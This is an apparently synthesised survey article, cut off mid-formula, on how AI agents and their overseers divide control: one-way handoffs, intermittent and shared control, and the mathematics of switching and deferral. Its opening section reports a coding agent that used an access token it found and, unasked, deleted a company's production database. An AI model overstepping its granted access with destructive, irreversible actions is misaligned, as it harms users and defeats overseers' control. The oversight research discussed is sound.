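# One-way handoff, shared control and intermittent control between AI agents and their overseers

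## Three ways to divide control, and three weaknesses of overseers

An AI agent is a system that acts by default, such as a self-driving car, a robot searching a building or a language model running commands on a computer. Its overseer is the person or stronger AI model that can approve, advise, correct, stop or replace it. When the agent meets something it cannot safely handle, control can pass to the overseer permanently or temporarily, or be shared by both. Research on multi-agent systems has long studied this choice as adjustable autonomy. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in agents built on language models, which must decide when to act, ask, wait or transfer control while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way.

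On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the database with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that an outage of more than 30 hours followed.

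Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was fixing something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole Railway account. It sent the delete command as a step towards its fix, though nobody had asked for a deletion. A person deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface the agent called ran the command at once. PocketOS's founder said the backups were deleted too, but Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable, and that Railway has since recovered the data and applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made either way.

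Suppose the agent had stopped after writing the command but before sending it. Under a one-way handoff, it would give the whole task to an engineer and not resume. The agent could do no more harm, but the engineer would inherit a half-finished repair and have to work out what the agent was attempting. Under step-level approval, the engineer would approve or reject only this command, and the agent would then carry on with the deletion or try something else. Railway's dashboard already had a similar feature, which collects changes into a list where a person can review them and discard individual ones before any take effect.

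Shared control fits this case badly. The engineer and the agent would both work on the database, and the system would combine their commands as they came in. But the system can't average deleting a database and keeping it the way a car can average two steering angles. The nearest equivalent is a rule that blocks the agent's commands only when they conflict with what the engineer is doing at that moment.

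### Four questions about any transfer of control

Intermittent control lies between the one-way handoff and shared control. The overseer takes over for a stretch and then gives control back, possibly many times. In its smallest form, step-level intervention, the overseer approves, blocks, answers or replaces a single action. The structures differ in who may start and end the transfer, what passes to the overseer (advice, a veto or the action itself), and what happens if nobody responds. The table shows the typical arrangement for each, though designs vary.

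| Structure | Who may start it | What passes | Who may end it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way handoff | The agent, or an overseer who seizes the task | The rest of the task | Nobody; the agent does not resume | The agent stops safely or carries on unaided |
| Intermittent control | Either side, or only one | Action, for a stretch | Either side, or both by agreement | The agent waits, stops safely or carries on unaided |
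| Step-level intervention | The agent by asking, a fixed rule, or a watching overseer | Advice, a veto or one action | It ends with the answer | The action waits, or runs when time is up |
| Shared control | Both sides act from the outset | Part of every command | Either side, by letting go, if the design allows | The agent's commands count in full, or the machine stops |

The term "shared control" has no settled definition. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), a robotics paper, counts all-or-nothing switching as one kind of shared control, along with direct and indirect blending. Direct blending combines the two sides' commands with a formula, while indirect blending finds the combined command by solving an optimisation problem. One indirect method changes the human's command only when it would lead to an unavoidable collision. Below, shared control means only that both sides act at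 the same time.

One answer to the opening question is mixed initiative, in which either the agent or the overseer may start a change of control. It can be combined with several of the structures. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a version with discrete transfers, in which the AI actively helps allocate control. It contrasts this with haptic shared control, where the human and the AI both exert force on the same physical control of a vehicle.

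An overseer can be given very little control. In remote assistance, for example, a distant person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and distinguishes two stronger powers. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent, while takeover lets the user work directly in the agent's environment or carry out steps of its workflow. With either power, the designer must decide whether an agent caught in mid-action should abort, finish the step or undo it.

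The right to start a transfer may also differ from the right to end it. In the model of *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human may override the robot without its agreement, but control returns to the robot only when both agree. Designers can easily neglect this handback. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant where cars merge close in front of them and sometimes forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it comes back on and signals that it is active. Herrmann treats interventions as always temporary, unlike an emergency stop.

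### In the loop and on the loop

Being in the loop differs from being on the loop in what happens when nobody responds, though people don't distinguish the two in everyday usage. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the roles by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

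On an older ten-level scale of automation, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, and the PocketOS case supports this. If the engineer is asleep, an approval rule keeps the database intact but delays the repair until morning, whereas with a ten-minute veto window the database is lost. Railway's 48-hour delay is also a veto window, but it is long enough for somebody to notice.

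A system's fallback is what it does when the overseer does not respond, and no single fallback is safe everywhere. Waiting does little harm when the pending action is a deletion, but a car in moving traffic cannot stop and wait for approval. Baum and Laux describe a car in which one driver holds several roles. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need confirmation, and on the loop for route changes, which the driver can overrule. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or overrule, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a third, anticipatory way of being on the loop.

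A person in the loop who must approve every decision provides no oversight if they click "approve" without judging any of them. The permission prompts of coding agents have made this danger familiar. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better than a perfunctory one in it. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often people on the loop are well prepared.

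### Slow, costly and partly informed

An overseer is slow if help arrives after a delay that matters. Whether it matters depends on the time budget, the time between a request for help and the moment when the agent needs it. A reply within a minute is soon enough for a paused software task but too late for a car about to hit a barrier. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that manual shutdown is adequate if a plant can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. If the plant would fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

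An overseer is costly if its attention is limited or somebody has to pay for it. Each call to a stronger AI model costs money. People have to put aside other work to answer, and their attention wears out. The user of a software agent is often its overseer too, so the same person pursues a goal and checks how the agent pursues it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop looking closely at what they approve after many prompts, so their answers carry less and less information.

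An overseer is partly informed if it sees less than the agent does or can no longer follow what the agent is doing. The command that deleted the PocketOS data contained the name of the operation and the ID of a storage volume, but nothing showing that a business depended on that volume. An engineer who saw only that line might have approved it in good faith. Too much information can have the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls may appear faster than anyone can read them.

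A separate weakness is that overseers can lose track of the situation even when they have every record available. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over an automated plant immediately has no time to do this.

An overseer can have some of these weaknesses without the others. A senior engineer who knows the system thoroughly may be both slow and expensive. A stronger AI model may answer quickly and cheaply but not know which database the customers use.

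Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation makes the human part of the job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes the moments when something has gone wrong. Those moments call for more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice because the machine has been doing the work. Watching the machine does not maintain the skill. She also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom have to step in.

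Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. Because theirs is a position paper and some of its evidence on coding agents comes from developers' own reports, the case for skill loss there is plausible but preliminary. The argument applies only partly to AI overseers. A stronger model does not lose skill between calls, but it can have just as little information about the past hour as a human overseer.

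### Being allowed to intervene and being able to

Rules about oversight tend to specify who has authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats authority as one condition among several. To be able to act, an overseer also needs the skill for the particular intervention, the willingness to make it, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with any other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible, given how often it is needed and how much time, effort and money it takes. Before any of that, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The founder of PocketOS had the authority to stop the deletion, but he had no sign that it was coming and no time to act.

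How much ability an overseer needs depends on the intervention. Herrmann orders interventions into six levels by mental effort, and a self-parking car illustrates the lower ones:

- At level 1 the driver pauses the car until a group of children has passed.
- At level 2 the driver takes the controls and parks by hand.
- At level 3 the driver changes a rule for this occasion, for instance how far the car keeps from a tree.
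- Level 4 covers changes that a user makes as an experiment, to see what the system does.
- Level 5 covers changes meant for a future period, whose effects the user cannot yet see.
- Level 6 covers changes to several connected processes, with side effects to watch.

Herrmann derived the order from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on users. It is still useful for thinking about permissions, because one login may allow all six even though an overseer who has just arrived may be fit only to use the pause.

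### Why one remedy can spoil another

More detail helps a partly informed overseer, but reading it takes time and attention, which slows the overseer down. Feng and colleagues found this tension in the step-by-step traces that many agents display, where too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Asking the overseer less often saves attention, but it leaves them less practiced and less familiar with the task when a question does come.

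One remedy for a slow overseer is a time limit after which the agent proceeds. This may be harmless if the overseer is well informed, but with a poorly informed overseer, the agent goes ahead because nobody understood the request in time. The opposite remedy is to slow the agent down. Bainbridge observed that if people are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when a faster method exists. She also reports an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

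Frequent transfers of control keep an overseer in touch with the task but also interrupt it. Some agents have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent handles sensitive sites such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues warn that this mode breaks up the work if it comes on too often, and a user who is watching may still not be paying attention. Shared control avoids the interruptions by keeping the overseer engaged throughout, but it requires the most attention.

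Each change of control also has a switching cost, meaning the time, effort or error it adds. A one-way handoff incurs this only once but gives up the agent's help for the rest of the task. Intermittent control keeps that help but incurs it every time control changes hands.

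## The mathematics of switching once or many times

A model for comparing one switch of control with many has to count both the switches and the work the overseer does between them. The usual model divides a task into steps. Before each step, a coordination rule picks whether the agent or the overseer acts, based on the information available then, such as what has happened so far or how confident the agent is in its next action. The chosen party acts, the situation changes and the next step begins.

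Let c be the cost of each step the overseer takes and k the cost of each change of control, in either direction. The agent starts in control, and its own steps cost nothing extra. A run of the task then scores

score = task reward − c × (overseer steps) − k × (changes of control)

and the best rule is the one with the highest average score. Because it is an average, a rule can be best in this sense and still offer no guarantee against a rare catastrophe.

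For a software agent that calls on a stronger model, c is mostly the price of the calls. The switching cost k includes the discount that the agent loses when it changes models between turns, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed (OpenAI's discount is 90%). *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a router that picks a model for each turn of an agent's work with tools. Compared with choosing each turn, picking a model only at the first turn cut costs by 19% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Keeping the current model for as long as the router expected it to be correct cost 7.3% more than choosing each turn, at similar accuracy. In that setting, k was too small to justify switching less often.

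Under a one-way handoff, the rule only has to specify the step at which the overseer takes over. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem and solve it backwards from the end of the task. At the last step, one compares the expected result of handing over with the expected result of letting the agent continue. The better of the two is the value of reaching that step with the agent still in control. One can then use that value to make the same comparison a step earlier, and so on back to the start.

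*STARE* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that answer questions about long videos and must decide when to stop gathering evidence. The best policy stops at the first checkpoint where committing to an answer is no worse than the best way of continuing. In a handoff, committing corresponds to giving the overseer the rest of the task. The value of continuing depends on what the agent would do later, and no formula gives it, so the method learns the comparison from recorded runs.

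Intermittent control replaces this one decision with a decision at every step. In a 20-step task, a one-way rule can produce 21 patterns of control, since it can hand over before any of the 20 steps or not at all. A rule that may switch freely can produce 2²⁰ patterns, or just over a million.

### Why an ideal controller never loses by being able to switch back

Every one-way rule is also a switching rule, one that keeps the overseer in control at every step after the overseer first takes over. The set of switching rules therefore contains all the one-way rules and many others, so the best switching rule scores at least as well as the best one-way rule, whatever c and k are. If the penalty for each switch is high enough, the best switching rule switches once or never.

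One can also treat a one-way handoff as the same problem with an infinite penalty for handing control back. Lowering a penalty cannot make the best available plan worse, because the old plan is still available and does at least as well as before.

Research on teams of software agents made a practical case for the same conclusion long before language models. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) proposed avoiding "rigid one-shot transfers of control" by using strategies that list who should hold a decision, in what order and for how long at most. If the first person does not decide in time, the decision passes to the next on the list, which may be the agent itself. An agent that can take a decision back can try people who would otherwise be too risky to ask. For example, if it permanently hands a decision to a colleague who answers only half of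 her messages, half the time nobody will make it, but a ten-minute limit keeps the delay to ten minutes at most.

The argument compares the best one-way rule with the best switching rule, given the same information. It still holds when that information is poor. A controller designed with the knowledge that it overlooks three hard steps in ten could allow for this by leaving the overseer in charge once the first one appears. A one-way rule can do better in practice only if the switching rule actually built falls short of the best one.

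Switching can fall short when the trigger, the rule or signal that starts a transfer of control, does not always fire. A one-way rule needs its trigger to work once, while an intermittent rule that hands control back after each difficulty needs it to work every time.

Another is to ignore cold starts, in which an overseer does worse just after taking over than it would have if it had already been in control. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to avoid one. AI models can have the same trouble when they continue another model's work. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares conversations in which one model writes every turn with conversations in which a different model takes over. Even a switch at the final turn changed performance measurably, and the models' ordinary benchmark scores did not predict the change. The change depended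 partly on which model had written the earlier turns and partly on how susceptible the new model was to text it had not written.

Finally, the rule for handing back control may be bad because its designers had to learn it from limited data or gave it too little information. In a simulation in *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), a permanent handoff succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, while a rule that lent control for one step at a time succeeded in 63.0% at nearly the same cost. However, the one-step rule used only the latest warning signal, and the handoff rule used the accumulated record.

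The argument also assumes that the option to hand the task back does not change anyone's behaviour. An engineer who expects to return it in a minute may read less of the log than one who has to finish it.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and steps 6, 12 and 18 are hard. Under a one-way rule, the overseer takes over at step 6 and does the remaining 15 steps, with one switch. Under an intermittent rule, the overseer does only the 3 hard steps and hands control back after each one, with 6 switches. If each overseer step costs c and each switch costs k, the one-way rule costs 15c + k and the intermittent rule costs 3c + 6k. The one-way rule is cheaper when a switch costs more than 2.4 times as much as an overseer step.

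The two rules also differ in how often the task succeeds. Suppose that easy steps never fail, whoever takes them. At a hard step the agent fails 20% of the time, an overseer who has just taken over fails 5% of the time, and an overseer who was already in control fails 1% of the time. The task succeeds only if all three hard steps do:

- The agent alone succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.
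- Under intermittent control the overseer starts cold each time, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%.
- Under the one-way handoff the overseer starts cold only once, which gives 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 93%.

Now suppose the trigger detects each hard step only 70% of the time. Under intermittent control, the chance of getting through each hard step becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 90.5%, and the chance of getting through all three is 74%. Under the one-way rule, the success rate falls less, to 86% of tasks, because a missed trigger only delays the handoff. If the trigger misses step 6 and the agent gets through anyway, the handoff can still happen at step 12 or step 18. The agent faces step 18 alone only if the trigger has missed all three hard steps, which happens 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% under intermittent control.

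| Rule | Overseer steps | Switches | Success, every hard step noticed | Success, 70% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 0 | 51% | 51% |
| Intermittent control | 3 | 6 | 86% | 74% |
| One-way handoff at the first hard step noticed | 15 | 1 | 93% | 86% |

The overseer steps and switches in the table are for a trigger that notices every hard step.

This ranking depends on the overseer staying competent and available throughout. If tiredness raised the overseer's failure rate at steps 12 and 18 from 1% to 10%, the one-way rule would succeed only 77% of the time even with a perfect trigger, which is worse than intermittent control. The one-way rule also gives the overseer 12 easy steps, and a 1% failure rate on each of those would lower its success rate to about 83%. If the overseer had to leave after step 6, the task would stop there, because the agent does not resume after a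 one-way handoff.

The example also illustrates the nesting argument. The figure of 2.4 comes from comparing two fixed rules, but an ideal controller could choose other patterns. If we ignore failure rates and require only that the overseer cover the three hard steps, the controller can hand back during the five easy steps between one hard step and the next. This saves 5c and requires two switches, so it is worthwhile if k is below 2.5c. After step 18 only two easy steps remain, and handing back for them requires one switch, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 2c.

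When k is 2.2c, the pattern with the lowest total hands control back after steps 6 and 12 but lets the overseer finish after step 18. Its total is 16c, compared with 16.2c for the intermittent rule and 17.2c for the one-way rule. An ideal controller would choose the one-way rule only when k is above 2.5c, where that rule has the lowest total of all patterns.

Cold starts move this boundary. Handing back before step 18 lowers the chance of getting through that step from 99% to 95%. If a switch and an overseer step each cost c, handing back for the five easy steps saves 3c overall. The lower chance of success outweighs that saving once success is worth more than 75c, because 4% of 75c is 3c. Switching can therefore be a poor choice for a long task with a valuable result, even when each switch costs little.

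### Two layers of decisions

The example was small enough to solve by hand, but *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method. It models switching as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The process has two layers. In the upper layer, a rule determines who acts now, based on the current situation and who acted last. In the lower layer, the person or machine in control acts, and the environment moves to a new situation.

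Their cost for each step has separate terms for the action, the controller and the switch:

cost of a step = cost of the action in this situation + cost of giving control to whoever acts + cost of switching from whoever acted before

The switching term is zero if the same party keeps control. It may also depend on the direction of the switch, so an infinite penalty for switching from overseer to agent makes the handoff one-way.

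The best rule again comes from working backwards. Write V(t, s, d) for the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, when the situation is s and d acted last. Then

V(t, s, d) = the minimum, over each candidate d′, of [control cost of d′ + switching cost from d to d′ + expected value of (action cost + V(t+1, s′, d′))]

where s′ is the next situation. The value after the final step is zero, so one can fill in the last step first and then each earlier one.

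When switching has a cost k, a good rule transfers control only if the expected benefit exceeds k. Let D be the expected cost of letting the agent act now minus the expected cost of letting the overseer act now, including all later costs but excluding the cost of switching at this step. If the agent is in control, the rule switches to the overseer only when D is greater than k. If the overseer is in control, the rule switches back only when D is less than −k. Between −k and k, whoever has control keeps it. If k is zero, this band disappears, and control switches whenever the other party has a lower expected cost.

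In practice, nobody knows in advance how a particular driver will behave or how traffic will develop. The algorithm starts with wide ranges of plausible values for both, narrows them as data comes in, and plans at each stage as if the most favourable values in the ranges were true. This leads it to try options with little data. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its regret, the total amount by which it performs worse than the best switching rule, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

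They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road in episodes of ten steps. The penalty was 0 for driving on clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine driver had trained on roads without other cars and drove almost perfectly on them. The simulated human estimated the penalties ahead with some random error and drove better than the machine in heavy traffic. Over many episodes, the algorithm learned to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and switch to the human as traffic grew. In heavy traffic, it switched to the human more often when there was no penalty for human time or for switching.

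For one human and one machine, the algorithm did about as well as a standard learning method that ignores the two layers, and its theoretical guarantee is weaker. The layers helped when ten different human drivers shared the same kind of road. Because the algorithm learns about the road separately from the drivers, it could pool that knowledge across all ten teams, and its regret was much lower than the standard method's.

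The model leaves out cold starts because it assumes that how each party acts depends on the situation and not on whether control has just changed hands. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues say that human agents often violate this assumption, but they expect their results to carry over if the change in behaviour is gradual enough. In the worked example, the model would also need to record, in each situation, whether the overseer was already in control. Without this information, the planner would use a single failure rate for the overseer and would not account for the greater safety of keeping the overseer in control.

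An overseer may try to take over and fail, or may intend to take over but never do it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* includes this in its calculation. If an attempt carries a penalty of h and succeeds with probability p, it is worth making only when human control is better by at least h/p. If attempts succeed half the time, this threshold is 2h.

The paper tests the resulting rule on a simulated drone that descends to a target height in 30 steps. The simulated human brings the drone to the target faster than the autopilot but at a higher cost. The best switching rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the human alone and 45.6 for the autopilot alone. A cruder rule gave control to the human whenever the drone was too far off target and returned it to the autopilot once the error was small. Its total cost was 55.3, worse than never switching.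 The cruder rule switched control an average of 0.92 times per run, compared with 1.8 for the best rule, so its poor result seems to come from switching at the wrong moments rather than too often.

The test favours the best rule, which used the exact probability that the simulated human would override at each step. The test also did not include a one-way handoff. But it does show that the guarantee for an ideal controller does not apply to a simple rule of thumb.

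### Deferring single tokens or the rest of a text

If nobody can write down the best rule for switching, a designer can train one from examples, an approach called learning to defer. Most such methods either pass a whole problem to an expert or keep all of it. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) let a system pass on part of a long output, such as a summary or a route. This allows a fairly direct comparison of switching once with switching many times. The agent is a model that takes little compute to run, and the overseer is a model or solver that takes much more.

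In token-level deferral, the rule makes a choice for each token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is an average over all positions in the output:

loss at position j = the error in the agent's token, if the agent keeps it, or the cost of the overseer's token, if the rule defers

The error can be as simple as 1 for a wrong token and 0 for a right one. The penalty for deferring can be a fixed amount or the overseer's own error. Control is decided again after each token, and the agent continues from a text that may already contain some of the overseer's tokens. One good token from the overseer early on can keep the agent from making errors later.

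In one-time deferral, the rule picks a single position j, and the overseer completes everything from there:

loss = the error in the agent's output before position j + the cost of having the overseer complete the rest

Choosing the first position gives the overseer the whole task, and choosing the position after the last gives it none. This is a one-way handoff, except that the rule sets the handoff point based on the input and the agent's draft rather than on how the task unfolds.

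Neither formula includes a penalty for switching. This doesn't affect the ranking of one-time rules that hand over at all, since they all switch exactly once. But a token-level rule can alternate between agent and overseer at every word without penalty. Two language models might work together this way with modest overhead, but a human overseer could not.

Both losses jump when the rule changes its choice, so they are hard to minimise directly. Rayan and Tewari replace them with smoother losses and prove that, with unlimited data, a rule that minimises the smoother loss also minimises the original one.

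In the first experiment, a small language model summarised news articles in up to 20 tokens, and a larger version of the same model acted as overseer. In the second, a neural network planned tours of 50 cities for the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The overseer was Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Gurobi can complete a partial tour but cannot choose one city at a time, so only one-time deferral was possible.

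For each method, the researchers plotted loss against the number of tokens deferred and measured the area under the curve (smaller is better). The table gives the reduction in that area compared with deferring at random, averaged over five runs.

| Method | News summaries | Travelling-salesman tours |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that defers all or nothing | 0.35% | 6.23% |
| One-time deferral, learned rule | 2.35% | 11.52% |
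| Token-level deferral, learned rule | 7.63% | not possible |
| Best possible result | 15.48% | 100% |

On the summaries, switching many times did much better than switching once. Even simple token-level rules, which deferred whenever the small model was unsure of its next word, improved on random deferral by 5.1% and 5.5%, more than the learned one-time rule did. One-time rules based on the small model's confidence did worse than random deferral on both tasks.

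The size of the gap warrants caution. The researchers trained and tested the token-level rule only on summaries of fewer than 15 words, while the one-time rule also had to handle longer ones. The one-time rule's small gain on summaries varied a good deal between runs. The test also had no penalty for switching, which is the most favourable condition for frequent switching.

Rayan and Tewari's results on one-time deferral also bear on the nesting argument. They varied the number of positions at which the rule could hand over. For summaries, a rule with 4 permitted positions improved on random deferral by 2.50%, while a rule with all 21 improved on it by 1.17%. An ideal rule with 21 options would do at least as well as one with 4, since it could ignore the other 17. The learned rule did worse because it had to distinguish neighbouring positions that differed only slightly. Their theoretical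 bound on the learning error also grows with the number of permitted positions. For tours, the best rule had 45 permitted positions and improved on random deferral by 11.52%, against 10.95% with all 51, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The token-level results show that, at least for text, a rule with a million possible patterns can be learned, even though 21 choices can already be too many to learn well. A token-level rule learns one repeated judgement, whether the next token needs help, instead of learning each pattern separately. Every position of every training text provides an example of that judgement.

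### Learning when to take control back

With summaries, the agent can learn from its overseer during training. In many real tasks, though, it first meets its overseer when something has already gone wrong. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a test of this harder case. YRC stands for "yield and request control", since the agent must learn both to give up control and to ask for it back.

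In each environment, an agent and an overseer take turns controlling the same body, such as a video-game character or a robot arm. The agent has mastered an easier version of the task, and the overseer is good at the harder version used in the test. In one environment, the agent has learned to find a key and open a door on a 5-by-5 grid and is tested on an 8-by-8 grid. In another, a robot arm must handle shapes and colours that were not in its training. The coordination rule chooses which of the two acts at each step. The researchers train this rule on the easy tasks, without the overseer.

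The score is the reward from the environment minus a penalty for using the overseer. The penalty is a fraction of the average reward the overseer earns per step, and the benchmark combines results for several fractions up to 1. When the fraction is 1, a rule that always uses the overseer scores about zero. There is no penalty for switching.

Choosing among candidate rules before the test is difficult because neither the overseer nor the hard tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the easy tasks, with a poorly trained copy of the agent in the agent's role and the fully trained agent in the overseer's. The rule that does best in this simulation is then used in the real test. Rules chosen this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

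The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments (3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm), training and testing more than 2,600 rules. Most methods called the overseer when the agent's confidence was low or when its surroundings looked unfamiliar. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking for help at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

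To estimate the best possible result, the researchers also trained rules directly on the test tasks with the overseer present, an advantage no real designer would have. Ordinary methods came close to this estimate in only three environments. The gap was widest for the robot arm. When the arm had to pack boxes, even the weakest of the specially trained rules scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. In the other four robot tasks, the specially trained rules were ahead by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task. The true gap may be larger, since training may not have found the best possible rules.

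The researchers then asked which part of the ordinary methods was at fault. Replacing the rehearsal with a perfect prediction of test results helped little in most environments. Replacing the candidate rules with those from the special training improved results greatly in 10 of the 19. So the methods were mostly choosing well from a poor set of candidates. Each candidate typically compared a single number, such as the agent's confidence, with a fixed threshold. Such a rule cannot express a plan like "keep the overseer until the arm has put the block down".

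YRC-Bench does not include a one-way handoff, so it cannot show which structure is better. It measures how far learned switching rules fall short of the ideal controller in the nesting argument, under conditions that make switching easy. Its simulated overseers choose each action from the current situation alone, so they have no cold start and never tire. Switching also carries no penalty, which makes the random method look better than it should. A rule that tosses a fair coin at every step switches control about half the time, or roughly 50 times in a 100-step task, and few human overseers would tolerate that.

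## Permanent handoff from one AI model to another

A strong AI model may cost several times as much as a cheap one for the same task, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which tasks need the strong one. A developer can therefore start with the cheap model and switch to the strong one only if trouble appears. If the strong model then keeps the task to the end, the switch is a one-way handoff in which the cheap model is the agent and the strong one is the overseer.

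Permanent handoffs are easiest to study without confounding factors when both parties are AI models. An engineer who takes over a half-finished repair may arrive late and skim the log, whereas a model starts within seconds and processes everything it receives. Researchers can therefore focus on what the overseer costs and what it inherits. They can also replay a task from the same point many times and change only the information passed between the models.

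### An accumulated warning signal

The permanent handoff that Lei and Huang simulated also works with real language models. Their method, TACIT-Switch, adds up signs that the cheap model is in trouble. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it looks for five signs after each action: a repeated action, a short cycle of actions, low confidence in the chosen action, an invalid command, and surroundings that do not change. It weights the signs and keeps a running total:

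risk at a step = weighted sum of the signs at that step

accumulated risk = sum of the risks at all steps so far

One odd action adds little, but a long series of them adds up. None of the signs can be negative, so the total never falls, even if the cheap model recovers. From this total the method computes a handoff score:

score = chance that the strong model can do this task × chance that the accumulated risk has passed this task's danger level

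The first chance depends on features of the task and stays fixed, while the second grows with the accumulated risk. The strong model takes over permanently the first time the score reaches a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the strong model has an 80% chance of solving the task, the handoff comes when the second chance reaches 25%. If the strong model has only a 15% chance, the score can never reach 0.2, so the cheap model keeps the task. Lei and Huang chose the cut-off that solved the most tasks within a fixed budget on a separate set of tasks.

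Training is the harder part. To find the best step for a handoff, one could run the strong model from every step of every training run, but a task of 50 actions would then need up to 50 extra runs. Lei and Huang instead run each model once per training task, from the beginning, and learn from the pair of outcomes:

- If the cheap model fails and the strong one succeeds, a third model, the teacher, reads both runs. It marks the steps at which failure was becoming clear and recovery was still possible. The danger level must lie between the risk accumulated just before those steps and the risk at their end.
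- If both succeed, the danger level lies above all the risk that the cheap model accumulated, since it needed no rescue.
- If the strong model fails, the pair counts only as evidence about the first chance in the formula.

The method borrows its statistics from medical research, where the same kind of data arises when a patient falls ill at an unknown time between two check-ups. Training adjusts the weights and danger levels to make these records as probable as possible. The trained rule runs without the teacher or any extra model calls.

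The rule about failures of the strong model is a rough approximation. On 65 tasks that both models failed when each worked alone from the start, the strong model solved 12 when it took over after the cheap model's 16th action. The strong model's outcomes also depend on chance. Lei and Huang ran it three times on each of 100 training tasks, with some randomness in its choices, and the outcome varied between runs on 26 of them.

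### Comparison with other ways of dividing the work

The larger ALFWorld test had 274 tasks, each limited to 50 actions. The weaker model had 9 billion parameters and the stronger one had 27 billion. The compute figures are the number of calls to each model, weighted by the model's size.

| Rule | Tasks solved, of 274 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 48 | 99 |
| Choice of model before the task | 106 | 192 |
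| Strong model takes single actions | 110 | 177 |
| Cheap model for four actions, then continue or restart with the strong one | 115 | 190 |
| Handoff always after 16 actions | 137 | 181 |
| TACIT-Switch | 159 | 183 |
| Strong model alone | 163 | 208 |

TACIT-Switch came within four tasks of the strong model at 12% lower cost. It completed 22 more tasks than the fixed handoff after 16 actions, which is the most informative comparison because the two methods differ only in when the strong model takes over the cheap model's unfinished work. The advantage was smaller in a second run, which recorded the cheap model's confidence for every task. There, TACIT-Switch completed 153 tasks against 141 for the fixed handoff, at about 8% higher cost. The exact step also seems to matter less than these totals suggest, since handoffs a few actions before or after the teacher's recommendation often worked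 about as well.

A choice made before a task starts cannot use anything that happens during it, but more information about the task still helped. When this router received the same 12 task features as TACIT-Switch, it solved 127 tasks instead of 106.

The poor result for single actions is more surprising. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, report a much better one for the same kind of help in the same simulated household. In their method the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The program then measures how unsure the model was of its own words:

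uncertainty = −(1/L) × sum of log p over the L tokens of the action

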